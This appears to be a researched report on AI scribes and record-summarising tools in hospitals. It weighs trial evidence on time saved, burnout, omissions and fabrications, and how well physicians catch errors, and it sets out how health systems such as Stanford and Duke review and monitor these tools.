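Hospitals need a way to monitor scribes that doesn't depend on busy physicians filling in forms. The edit rate is attractive because the software can calculate it for every note. At UC Davis, the vendor compared each draft with the final version and reported the percentage of the note that physicians had kept, which the researchers converted to a percentage changed:

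edit rate = words added, replaced or deleted ÷ words in the final note

Technical problems limited the data to 960 notes. The median edit rate was 9.0 per cent, and physicians left 143 notes, or 14.9 per cent, unedited. Individual physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent.

A doctor who reads an accurate draft and signs it unchanged has the same edit rate as one who signs it without reading it. The UC Davis physicians had no concerns about two-thirds of the drafts they rated, so they could have left far more than 15 per cent unedited without letting any known error through. The edit rate therefore doesn't show how many of those 143 notes anyone read.

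A heavily edited note is also hard to interpret. The three ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated. Yet the median edit rate in their specialty was 34.4 per cent, about four times the rate in family medicine, though that figure is based on only 21 notes. The specialists may have been adding examination findings or adapting the text to their own style rather than correcting errors.

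The edit rate also gives every word the same weight. A doctor who deletes "start aspirin" from a draft, leaving a final note of 400 words, has an edit rate of 0.5 per cent. A doctor who rewrites the patient's history in a preferred style but leaves the aspirin in place might have a rate of 30 per cent. A hospital that ranked its doctors by edit rate would put the second doctor well ahead of the first.

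Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking changes in the share of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all, as an early sign that their vigilance has changed. This is more sensible than judging doctors by a single figure, but just as ambiguous. When edits fall, doctors may have stopped reading, or the vendor may have improved the software. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, point out that vendors can update a scribe without telling the hospital, so it may not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2. To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to compare a sample of signed notes with what people said in the room.

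### Time saved and burnout

Two randomised trials published in *NEJM AI* in late 2025 give the best evidence of what clinicians gain. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a two-month trial partly funded by the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two scribes or to a control group that worked as usual. Physicians using Nabla spent 9.5 per cent less time writing notes than the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2 per cent). Those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot saved 1.7 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the savings might be larger for those who used them more.

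Both groups' survey scores suggested less burnout and a lighter workload than in the control group, but the researchers say larger trials need to confirm this. Physicians said they "occasionally" came across clinically significant inaccuracies. The researchers recorded one adverse event, which was mild.

The other trial followed 66 clinicians for 24 weeks at UW Health in Wisconsin. Three groups started using a scribe made by Abridge at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare clinicians who had it with those still waiting. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day (0.36 hours) on notes. A combined score for work exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Professional fulfilment rose only slightly.

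Clinicians also appeared to save half an hour a day of work outside normal hours, but that result depended on a few extreme values. When Afshar and Baumann removed the top 3 per cent of observations, the saving shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The saving in time spent on notes persisted after a similar correction.

The Wisconsin notes scored well for quality, including 4.57 out of 5 for thoroughness, which covers major omissions, but the researchers list a language model as the judge. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, AI judges did little better than chance at telling a note with an omission from the correct version, so the thoroughness score is weak evidence that the notes were complete.

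Clinicians in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, and those who hoped it would help may have answered the surveys more favourably. Computer logs of time spent on notes are less prone to this bias. Two other studies had no control group, so their evidence is weaker still. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which covered 263 clinicians in six health systems, burnout among outpatient clinicians fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days. In *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*, it fell from 50.6 to 29.4 per cent after 42 days at Mass General Brigham, but only 30 per cent of the clinicians answered that survey, and those who had given up on the scribe may have been less likely to reply.

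A larger study compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at the same institutions and found only modest time savings. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that savings of this size are unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout. Clinicians in the study chose whether to use a scribe and had only about 20 visits a week, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. A busy family practice might have quite different results.

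### What a proper check would cost

Two more minutes of checking per note would roughly cancel the time saved in the Wisconsin trial. Clinicians saw a median of 50 patients a week before the trial began, or ten a day over a five-day week, so the daily saving of 22 minutes comes to roughly two minutes per patient. That saving already accounts for whatever checking the clinicians did, but the trial did not measure how thorough it was.

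*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a study of simulated primary care visits, reports that documentation took up 36.3 per cent of a visit without a scribe and 11.2 per cent with one. But when the researchers included the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing the draft, total visit length did not differ significantly.

The effect of an AI scribe on documentation time also depends on what it replaces. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* includes a pilot by Morey and colleagues in a department that had employed human scribes. For adult patients, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human one. A human scribe selects and corrects some of the material before the doctor sees the note, and with the AI scribe the doctor appears to have taken that work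 back. In another emergency department, an AI scribe was associated with 28 per cent less time on notes than standard documentation. However, physicians there used it in only 11 per cent of visits, mainly for less urgent patients who did not need an interpreter, and those notes may have been quicker to write anyway.

Draper and colleagues note that the number of errors in a draft affects how long a clinician needs to correct it, so more accurate drafts would take less time to check. Greater accuracy would save less time on finding errors, because a doctor has to read a note even if it contains no errors.

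There is still a good case for using scribes even if they save no time. The Wisconsin researchers interviewed ten participants and heard reports of closer attention to patients and less mental strain. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the software. A hospital could reasonably decide to use the saved minutes to check notes and keep the other benefits, but it is uncertain whether those benefits would last. Careful review after the visit need not reduce them if clinicians feel better because they no longer type during the visit, but it probably would if they feel better because they no longer have to think much about the note.

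Speakers at a National Academies workshop in April 2026 described what happens when physicians don't have enough time to review notes. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, Lee, an emergency physician, described a hypothetical physician who reviews a note in five seconds while managing five other things. He presented this as the reality behind the phrase "human in the loop", though the five seconds are an illustration, not a measurement.

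Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, told the same workshop that she doesn't use the scribe's assessment and plan at all, because writing them is part of how she thinks through a case. She compared one of her own plans, which included her reasons for reducing a patient's steroids and what to do if the swelling returned, with a scribe's plan that mostly listed drugs and doses. Her approach saves less time. But the unwanted aspirin and the wrong metformin advice at UC Davis were both treatment instructions, and a doctor who writes her own plan is much less likely to sign one she never gave.

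### How a signed error spreads

After a doctor signs a note, other people and software use it as a source. Lee traces an error from the scribe's note to the problem list, which sets out a patient's diagnoses, and from there to the hospital's analytics and to registries, which are databases of patients with a particular condition. An AI tool that later summarises the patient's notes may treat the error as confirmed history, and Lee calls the result "laundered history".

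Suppose Mr Hale's draft note wrongly records his brother's heart attack as his own, and his doctor signs it. A colleague reads the note and adds "previous heart attack" to the problem list. A registry of heart patients that draws on problem lists now includes him. When he goes into hospital a year later, an AI summary presents the heart attack as fact. A careful doctor checks the summary against the record and finds the heart attack in two places, which looks like confirmation, although both entries come from the same mistake.

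Omissions can spread too. If the note leaves out that Mr Hale stopped his statin, his drug list may still include it, and the next summary will probably list it as current. Every sentence in the original note may be true, so a doctor who later suspects a mistake may find nothing false there and would have to ask Mr Hale.

Lee's account is an argument, and his slides contain no data on how often this happens. Doctors' own mistakes can spread the same way, since colleagues copy text from old notes whoever wrote it. AI summaries could make the problem worse by restating an old error in new words, so that it no longer looks copied.

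The errors most likely to spread are the ones that sound plausible. In Yazdany's example, the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus" after she and a patient had decided to stop the drug, which suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects. Another speaker at the workshop, Jodyn Platt, showed a note in which any doctor who glanced at the draft would notice the problem. It reported, in sentence after sentence, that a patient had no pain lifting her leg to get on or off a motorcycle, a kayak, a yacht and several dozen other forms of transport.

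Correcting that sentence before sign-off means changing one word in the note. After sign-off, someone also has to find every referral, list and summary that drew on the note, because amending it may not update them.

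## Summaries written from the patient's record

The doctor who signs Mr Hale's discharge summary may have met him only on the last morning of his stay, after colleagues had admitted him, cared for him overnight and chosen his treatment. In that case, she can check the draft only against her colleagues' notes, because she wasn't there for the events it describes.

A full check covers both whether the summary's statements are supported and whether anything important is missing. The reviewer has to find a passage in the record that supports each statement, so a summary with 30 statements takes about 30 searches however long the patient stayed. Checking for omissions means reading the whole record, because a missing item could be anywhere in it. A summary can save more time when the record is long, but people are also less likely to check it for omissions.

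### Discharge summaries by doctors and by AI

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays, chosen at random from stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco, between 2019 and 2022. The reviewers did not know whether a physician or a language model had written each summary.

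The two versions were similar in overall quality. The AI versions were more concise and coherent but less comprehensive, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. Williams and colleagues also found more errors in the AI versions, mostly omissions.

Leaving information out makes a summary shorter and often easier to follow, so an omission can raise the summary's conciseness score while lowering its comprehensiveness score. An overall rating can hide this trade-off. Mr Hale's family doctor, who may not have access to the hospital's notes, cannot tell whether a short summary is complete.

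A Dutch academic hospital found much the same in April 2025. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The AI summaries scored lower for completeness, higher for conciseness and about the same for correctness, and both kinds had a median total of 14 out of 15. But both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5 per cent of cases and the AI summary in only 85.3 per cent, and they rejected nine AI summaries outright.

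Both studies compared a physician's summary with an AI draft, so they show what a signing doctor would have to correct but not whether the doctor would correct it. The San Francisco sample also excluded stays of more than six days, where there is more information that a summary could omit and more for a reviewer to read.

Stanford began using its own discharge summary tool on one hospital unit in August 2025. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that the physicians had lower burnout scores and noted some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations. A summary can take 15 to 30 minutes to write, so the physicians had much to gain from the tool. Like the UC Davis ratings of visit notes, their feedback covers only the errors they noticed.

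### Fifty drafts from an emergency department

Emergency department notes should be easier to check because the visit lasts hours instead of days and the doctor who signs the note has usually seen the patient. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested a tool called Y-KNOT-EDN at a 2,400-bed hospital in Seoul. The tool runs a small language model on the hospital's own computers. The team trained the model further on medical text and 592 real discharge cases.

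Y-KNOT-EDN receives only the first emergency department note and one other part of the record, which is the consultation request if the patient saw a specialist and the list of prescriptions if not. The team excluded parts of the record that were often incomplete or unreliable, to reduce false statements. As a result, the reviewer also has much less to check the draft against, but the draft can't include anything staff recorded only in the excluded parts.

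Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated EHR. After an hour's break, they repeated the same cases in a different order, this time editing AI drafts. Their median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. The department discharges roughly 42,000 patients a year, so saving 35 seconds per patient would save its doctors a little over an hour a day in total. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the true saving may be smaller, because the physicians had already worked through every case once.

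Three other emergency physicians then rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been produced.

| Average score | Physician's own note | Unedited AI draft | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

The physicians' edits made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and, according to the raters, slightly less correct. The differences in completeness and correctness were about a tenth of a point, and they were no longer significant when the researchers counted only the first rating of each draft. The raters also agreed rather poorly about correctness. The scores therefore don't establish that the edits did harm, but they also give no sign that the physicians' review made the notes more accurate.

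The researchers also checked the 50 drafts for errors and found six omissions and one fabrication. The fabrication recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced physician left it in.

A single error is too little evidence to estimate how often physicians miss errors or to show that junior doctors miss more of them. If the six were a random sample of emergency physicians, one miss would be compatible with a true miss rate from under 1 to about 64 per cent, and that range would apply only to this error. The error was also probably easier to catch than most, because an invented splint is fairly conspicuous and the physicians had written up the same patient not long before. If exactly one of six physicians misses an error, there is a one in six chance that it will be the least experienced, even if experience makes no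 difference. The rate of fabrication is almost as uncertain, since one in 50 drafts is compatible with a true rate from nearly zero to about 11 per cent.

The six omissions might have been more informative, but the audit tested whether physicians removed the fabrication, not whether they restored the missing items. The study therefore gives no miss rate for omissions, the more common error. The researchers looked for each missing item in the notes the six physicians had written by hand, and 21 of those 36 notes also lacked it. Song and colleagues take this to mean that the items were of low importance. That may be right, but doctors in a hurry leave out important things too, and the other 15 notes did include the item.

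### How Scout answers a question

A source link is a citation in an AI text that opens the passage of the record a statement is based on. Scout, a tool that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation built for Duke Health in North Carolina, attaches at least one source link to each statement it writes. The links remove most of the searching needed to confirm a statement.

Suppose a doctor opens Mr Hale's record and asks Scout when he stopped his statin and what has happened to his cholesterol since. She can limit the search to certain visits or dates. A language model then plans the work and runs narrower searches through his notes, drug orders and test results. Here it would first find the dates of the drug orders and then look for test results from the relevant period. It writes the answer from the passages it has collected and links to them. When she selects a link, Scout opens an "evidence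 card" showing the original note or test result. The median wait for an answer is 40 seconds, but one answer in ten takes more than two and a half minutes.

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) tested the tool with 20 Duke staff in seven specialties. Each person completed a set task for ten patients, five with Scout and five with the EHR alone. One task was to prepare a patient's case for a meeting of cancer specialists. The average time fell by 37.6 per cent, from 9.7 minutes with the EHR alone to 6.0 minutes with Scout, including the wait for Scout's answers.

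Senior physicians who did not know which method had produced each result scored the two about the same for accuracy and relevance, but scored Scout 0.84 points higher for completeness on a scale from 0 to 10. This seems at odds with the discharge summaries, where the AI versions left out more. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Participants in the Scout trial filled in a template, which made missing answers easier to notice than missing facts in the prose of a discharge summary. The trial also compared people using Scout with people searching alone, and people overlook things in long records. In a later survey of 100 users, some said that Scout had found information they had missed.

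The participants reported less mental effort with Scout but rated their own performance slightly lower. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of information they have found themselves. If so, the lower ratings may be a good sign, because less certain users have a reason to open the links.

The researchers checked every statement in Scout's answers for five patients by hand. Of 187 statements, six lacked proper support. Two of those were true but had inadequate citations, and the other four used outdated information or put symptoms in the wrong category. A later Duke paper mentions only that this review found no fabricated content, which is accurate but makes the result sound better than it was.

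### From a trial to the whole health system

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duke expanded access to Scout. While the trial was running in late 2025, 213 staff outside it also began using Scout, with training and written consent. Duke's security and governance reviews lasted for the first four months of 2026, while more specialties joined. On 9 July 2026, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts, mostly belonging to physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each user first had to take an online course of about 11 minutes.

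In the next 29 days, 1,768 people used Scout for the first time. By 6 August, after 11 months in all, 2,635 people had given it 80,465 tasks covering the records of 37,002 patients. The fifth of users who used it most accounted for 59 per cent of the tasks. Among people who had started before the July launch, about 60 per cent used it again in the following month. Of those the researchers could follow for longer, 46 per cent used it in the sixth month.

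Summaries were the most common request, at 40 per cent of tasks. Another 14.5 per cent, or about 11,600 tasks, were requests for a clinical document or note. Yeh and colleagues did not assess the quality of these outputs because they were studying adoption.

Duke logged every answer with its links, cost, response time and any user feedback. The log lets staff retest a task after the model changes and trace people who may have received a faulty answer. Users can also save a prompt as a "SmartTask" to reuse later. By the end of the study, they had saved and run 752 SmartTasks. Two had passed the review that Duke requires before offering a SmartTask to everyone who might need it. The rest belonged to individuals or small groups, and individuals could use their own without further testing as long as they checked the output each time.

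Duke's staff found two faults in Scout that show how much this arrangement relies on the reviewer. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task noticed that Scout sometimes misread doses written in words and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write doses could spot the error. Duke instructed the software to copy drug information word for word and not to calculate doses, and later applied that rule to all of Scout. A month later, testers found that a search could fail partway through and leave the model to write its answer without evidence. The developers moved the evidence check to immediately before the model writes.

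Neither fault was found during a clinician's routine check of an answer. Testers were looking for errors, and nobody was waiting for the summary. The dosing error never reached a patient's record. The study doesn't list every incident, so it can't show how many errors ordinary users caught or missed.

### ChatEHR and Hyperscribe

Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR is the closest equivalent to Scout. Both answer questions about one patient from inside the EHR, but Scout searches the record for relevant passages, while ChatEHR gives the language model everything from the sources and dates the user selects. If that is too much for the model to process at once, the software splits it into parts and combines the answers. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 clinicians on 9 September 2025. In roughly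 the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and used ChatEHR in 23,000 sessions. About 100 people used it on a typical day.

Stanford used another AI model to compare 719 of ChatEHR's summaries with the records. The model estimated an average of 2.33 unsupported statements per summary, of which 1.60 contradicted the record and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported statement. Staff read some of the pilot's errors themselves and found that most involved the order of events, a number, who had done something, or the purpose of the patient's treatment.

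A similar automated check of Scout's trial outputs flagged about 0.7 statements per output. This doesn't show that Scout is three times as accurate, because the Duke outputs came from set tasks, the Stanford ones came from whatever clinicians chose to ask, and the two checks used different AI models. The checks also make mistakes. In the five Duke cases checked by hand, the record supported 11 of the 17 statements that the AI had flagged.

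ChatEHR users have had less help with checking. Armitage (2025), writing for Stanford in June 2025, described citations as still in development, and Shah and colleagues still list them as planned. Users were told in the training video to verify answers before relying on them, but without links they have to find the source passages themselves. Stanford estimates that ChatEHR saves $2.2 million a year, assuming that each query saves ten minutes of searching. A clinician who looked up every statement in a long summary would lose much of that time, perhaps all of it.

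Despite these errors, the software can help clinicians find important records. One ChatEHR user described a biopsy for which nearly 70 laboratory stains had yielded only an uncertain cancer diagnosis. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another institution, and specialists then reached a definite answer. The user could check what ChatEHR had found by reading one report, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

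Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* attributes 60 per cent of use to connections that mainly run automations, which apply a fixed prompt to a whole group of patients without a user asking a question. One automation flags hospital patients who might be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians' feedback on its suggestions was 81 per cent positive, but that feedback covers only flagged patients, so it doesn't show whether the software missed others who were suitable. Stanford also tests its automations on cases that clinicians have already labelled, which can reveal missed patients.

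The same idea is central to a third system, Hyperscribe, which turns the audio of a visit into entries in the patient's record. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe it in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. Several of them work for Canvas Medical, the company behind Hyperscribe. Because the system starts from the conversation rather than the record, clinicians check its entries much as they would check an ambient scribe's, but it is relevant here because of how the company looks for errors.

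Twenty clinicians studied 823 cases and listed what a good output for each should contain. The company then scored seven versions of Hyperscribe against these lists. The median score rose from 84 to about 95 per cent, mostly when the company switched to newer language models, though the latest version still scored 80 per cent or less on a quarter of its outputs. Such a list can reveal omissions because the clinician writes it before seeing whether the software includes each item. The Hyperscribe clinicians saw some sample outputs while writing theirs, which makes their lists a little less independent. The work took 919 hours, or about 18 minutes per list, so a hospital could do this for a sample of cases but hardly for every draft.

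Hyperscribe's users also sent in 107 comments over three months. The share reporting errors fell from 79 to 30 per cent, and the company presents this as evidence that its fixes worked. They may have, but because this is a share of comments rather than notes, it would also fall if dissatisfied users stopped writing in. Feedback is similarly limited at Duke, where users rated only about 4 per cent of Scout's answers in its pilot, and at Stanford, where about 5 per cent of ChatEHR's users give feedback.

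### What source links can reveal

In their ChatEHR paper, Shah and colleagues warn that people may check less as they get used to AI text, and recommend tracking how often they look at the source documents. Yeh and colleagues measured who used Scout, how often, for what and at what cost, but not how often users opened an evidence card. The trial's researchers asked participants to verify their work, so its results are a poor guide to what people do unprompted. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a randomised trial of Epic's record summaries involving 284 physicians, but its stated purpose is to reduce their mental workload.

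Users are unlikely to open every link. The five Scout answers that Gao and colleagues checked by hand averaged 37 statements each. At ten seconds per statement, checking one answer would take about six minutes, which is more than the 3.6 minutes Scout saved per case in the trial and about as long as participants spent on the whole task. If those answers were typical, even people instructed to verify are unlikely to have opened all the links.

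A busy doctor will probably open only a few of the links. If one of 37 statements is false and she opens five links at random, she has about a one in seven chance of opening the one for the false statement. She can do better by concentrating on drug doses, diagnoses and anything that surprises her. Links make selective checking much quicker, which is a good reason to have them.

Opening the right link will usually expose an invention or a plain contradiction. If the summary gives Mr Hale's potassium as 5.0 and the linked result is 3.5, the doctor can see the mistake at once. Other errors are harder to detect this way, because a statement can match a passage that is itself old or wrong. If Scout lists a drug that he took last year as current, the link opens a genuine note from when he was taking it, and she needs a more recent note to learn that he has stopped. If a colleague has signed a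 note that wrongly records his brother's heart attack as his own, the link will lead to that note and appear to confirm the error. And if the software has added up his doses wrongly, the linked passage is correct, so she has to redo the sum to find the mistake.

The links can't show what the summary leaves out, because each one is attached to a sentence in it. A doctor could open all 37 links, find support for every statement, and still not know that the summary had left out a drug allergy. She could ask Scout whether Mr Hale has any allergies, and it might well find the answer. But she has to think of asking, and a summary that looks thorough gives her little reason to.

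The tool's settings can also cause omissions. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced Scout's option to search a patient's entire history with a two-year window, partly to control costs. The median cost of a task was $1.51 with the full history and $0.13 with the past 30 days. Users can still search further back by entering the dates. Suppose Mr Hale reacted badly to a heart drug three years ago and no later note mentions it. A summary based on the past two years would leave out the reaction, even though every link in the summary worked. To learn about it, his doctor would have to search the older notes or ask him.

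## How a health system reviews an AI tool

Duke set Scout's two-year search window for all its users. A doctor reading one summary can do little about that decision and may not know it was made. A health system should make and check such decisions during institutional review.

Suppose Mr Hale's family doctor and her colleagues ask their health system for an ambient scribe. The table below follows their request from the first form to the day the health system stops using the product. It combines the tasks that Joyce and colleagues recommend with the process at Stanford Health Care, which Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) describe in *Standing on FURM ground*. The failures in the table are examples of what could go wrong with a scribe.

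| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | Failure to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Assessment team, with the doctors who asked | The problem, the users and what happens to each draft | The system buys a scribe for clinics whose real problem is a shortage of nurses |
| Privacy, security and legal review | Security and compliance staff | Where recordings go, who can open them and how long the vendor keeps them | Patients' conversations leak |
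| Vendor questions | The IT employee responsible for the tool | Known faults, test results and plans for updates | The vendor changes the language model without telling anyone |
| Risk rating | Governance team | How likely and how serious each kind of error is | A tool that drafts treatment plans gets the same light review as one that books rooms |
| Local test | Governance team | Drafts compared with what people said in local clinics | The scribe does well in a demonstration but badly with interpreters |
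| Approval | Committee of senior leaders | Combined findings, costs and named owners | Nobody is responsible when something goes wrong |
| Pilot | The tool's owners and the governance team | Errors, complaints and time spent in a few clinics | A fault reaches every clinic at once |
| Launch | Governance committee | Pilot results and completed training | Doctors use the scribe for visits on which nobody tested it |
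| Monitoring | The tool's owners, or senior leaders if the problem is serious | Samples of notes, safety reports and usage | Accuracy falls and nobody notices |
| Retirement | The tool's owners and the governance committee | Results below a limit set before launch | A poor tool stays because doctors are used to it |

Health systems organise these steps differently. At Bryan Health in Nebraska, a workgroup first decides whether a proposal needs a full review. If it does, five groups covering clinical care, IT and security, law and compliance, quality, and data analysis each apply their own 12 questions. The workgroup then combines the answers into one risk profile for the staff who will introduce the tool.

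The clinician's check of each note becomes part of the review at the risk-rating stage. The team that wants the scribe has to list what could go wrong and propose a way to reduce each risk. For most errors, it will probably propose that the doctor read the note. Joyce and colleagues say such measures should be practical and should not create undue burden. Reviewers could therefore ask how many minutes the team expects doctors to spend checking each note, and whether the clinic's schedule includes that time.

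Some health systems first run a new tool without showing clinicians its output. At NYU Langone Health, staff monitor a new tool in the background for months before showing its alerts to a small group of physicians, according to TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*. Stanford calls the hidden phase a silent deployment. In a silent test of a scribe, the tool would record visits and draft notes that nobody used, while doctors wrote their own. Reviewers could then compare each draft with the recording and with the doctor's note, which the draft had not influenced.

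A silent test would give the hospital a good estimate of the share of drafts with errors, but not of the miss rate, because no doctor would be checking the drafts. To estimate that, someone would have to compare signed notes with recordings during the pilot.

### Stanford's FURM assessment

Stanford Medicine says it assesses all its AI initiatives using FURM, short for "fair, useful and reliable models". An assessment starts when a clinician, researcher or vendor brings a proposed use to the health system's data science team. A coordinator from that team runs the assessment, and specialists in areas such as medicine, finance, ethics and IT each do part of it.

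The assessment has three stages:

- **What and why.** The assessors establish what problem the tool would solve, who would act on its output, what it would cost and earn, and what ethical problems it raises. The model doesn't have to exist yet.
- **How.** They work out how to connect the tool to the hospital's systems, how to train staff, and who will be responsible for the tool and its budget.
- **Impact.** They plan how to measure the tool's effects, monitor it, and update or retire it.

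A committee of hospital and medical school leaders reads the reports at a monthly meeting and recommends which proposals should advance. If the assessors advise against a proposal, they talk with the people who submitted it about changes that might alter that advice.

The framework responds to what Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, calls "pilotitis," or running one pilot after another without results. In Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024), he says that even a good model might help only 50 patients, and that its benefit depends on whether busy staff have time to use it. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating one model into clinical work can cost more than $200,000.

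Their paper gives the results of the first six assessments.

| Proposed use | Patients affected per year | Financial projection | Advanced to implementation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | About 1,400 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Estimating calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Pays for itself | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside support | No |
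| Screening for a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside support | No |
| Improving documentation and billing codes for hospital patients | About 35,000 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside support | No |

Both tools that advanced could pay for themselves, and none of the three that needed outside support advanced. Callahan and colleagues say that a tool can be approved without being self-supporting, and six cases are too few to show otherwise. But the reasons they give for holding tools back are largely about cost and the number of patients who would benefit. The heart attack tool would have helped too few people, and the plan for cancer patients required full-time nurses. A hospital has to consider these things, but they are weak evidence of whether a tool is safe.

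### One assessment from start to finish

Callahan and colleagues include the full assessment for peripheral arterial disease, with confidential figures removed. In this disease, narrowed arteries reduce the blood supply to the limbs, usually the legs. Many people don't learn they have it until it is advanced, when they may need an amputation. The proposed model would use a patient's record to estimate the probability of the disease within a year. Patients with a high score would have a test that compares blood pressure in the ankle and the arm, then see a specialist if necessary.

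The team compared two ways of using the model. In one, the doctor sees an alert during the patient's visit. In the other, nurses review the day's scores and refer patients directly to a specialist. A simulation assigned a value to each outcome, with 1 for a healthy, untreated person. Someone without the disease who takes medication for it has a value of 0.95. A patient with the disease who takes medication has a value of 0.9, and a patient with moderate disease who doesn't take it has a value of 0.85. On this scale, medicating a healthy person does as much harm as failing to medicate someone with moderate disease, because each lowers the value by 0.05.

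The team then calculated how much of the possible benefit the hospital would actually get:

share of possible benefit = (benefit with real staffing − benefit of treating nobody) ÷ (benefit with unlimited staffing − benefit of treating nobody)

The number of specialists mattered more than the number of nurses. If the specialist could see two patients a day, the benefit stopped rising once the nurses could follow up about three a day. In the version with alerts, the best model did better than flagging every patient only if doctors read more than 40 per cent of the alerts. When they read fewer, the specialist had room for most of the referrals, so how well the model chose patients mattered less.

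The financial projection was favourable, but a large share of the profit came from testing patients who turned out not to have the disease. Profit also rose with the number of patients flagged. The assessors warned that insurers might object.

The ethics section raised other problems. One aim of the model was to find more cases among patients who were not white men, but most of the people it would screen were white. It was unclear who would track the tool's use, and nobody had tested its safety or defined what a safety test should involve.

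The assessors recommended going ahead after each stage. The second stage led to a silent deployment, in which a wrong score could not affect a patient's care. The third produced a plan for a 12-month trial in which staff would contact a randomly chosen group of high-risk patients. Unlike a test of the model's accuracy, the trial could show whether using the model this way led to more diagnoses and better treatment.

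The assessment has two weaknesses as an independent check. The data science team assessed a model it had developed, although the leadership committee was separate. Joyce and colleagues advise having different people run and oversee a deployment, if possible. The ethics section also relied on an interview with only the project's design leads, whereas Callahan and colleagues say these interviews normally include clinicians and patient representatives.

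### A shorter review for draft replies

The data science team reviewed only the ethics of using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages. Callahan and colleagues say the project didn't need estimates of usefulness or cost, and it went on to a pilot.

Much of the simulation wouldn't apply to draft replies, because they don't send patients to a specialist with two free appointments a day. But the team also used the simulation of alerts to examine what clinicians do with a model's output. The team varied the probability that doctors would read an alert and recalculated the benefit.

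A hospital could do the same with the miss rate for a scribe. Suppose its clinics produce 100,000 notes a year and 5.3 per cent of the drafts contain a serious error, the rate that physicians reported at UC Davis. If doctors fail to correct one in ten of these drafts, about 530 notes with a serious error enter the record. If they fail to correct two-thirds, as physicians did with faulty replies in the MedStar simulation, about 3,500 do. Nobody knows which figure is closer for visit notes. A committee that saw both would know how much its approval depended on doctors catching errors, and might ask for a measurement of the miss rate before launch.

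FURM's ethics interviews do include a question about whether the hospital has realistic assumptions about how clinicians will respond to a model. The team could therefore have discussed the problem without a simulation, but Callahan and colleagues don't report what the team concluded about draft replies.

### Duke's register and checkpoints

Duke Health first requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The requirement covers machine learning as well as formulas and rules that clinicians have agreed on. A hospital that registered only products sold as AI could overlook an old risk score that affects just as many patients.

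The Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight Committee reviews the registered tools. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) reported in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* that the committee was managing 52 models and had begun adding them in January 2021. Duke Health places checkpoints when a team designs or selects a tool, and again at testing, demonstration and deployment.

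Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists evidence that a team can submit shortly before clinical use, including a training plan, a fact sheet for users, screenshots, and a record of any changes that might affect how regulators classify the tool. For an AI scribe, the screenshots would show whether the doctor can open the transcript beside the draft, which affects how well she can check it. The committee may also require approval from an institutional review board, which reviews the ethics of research, before the tool is used clinically.

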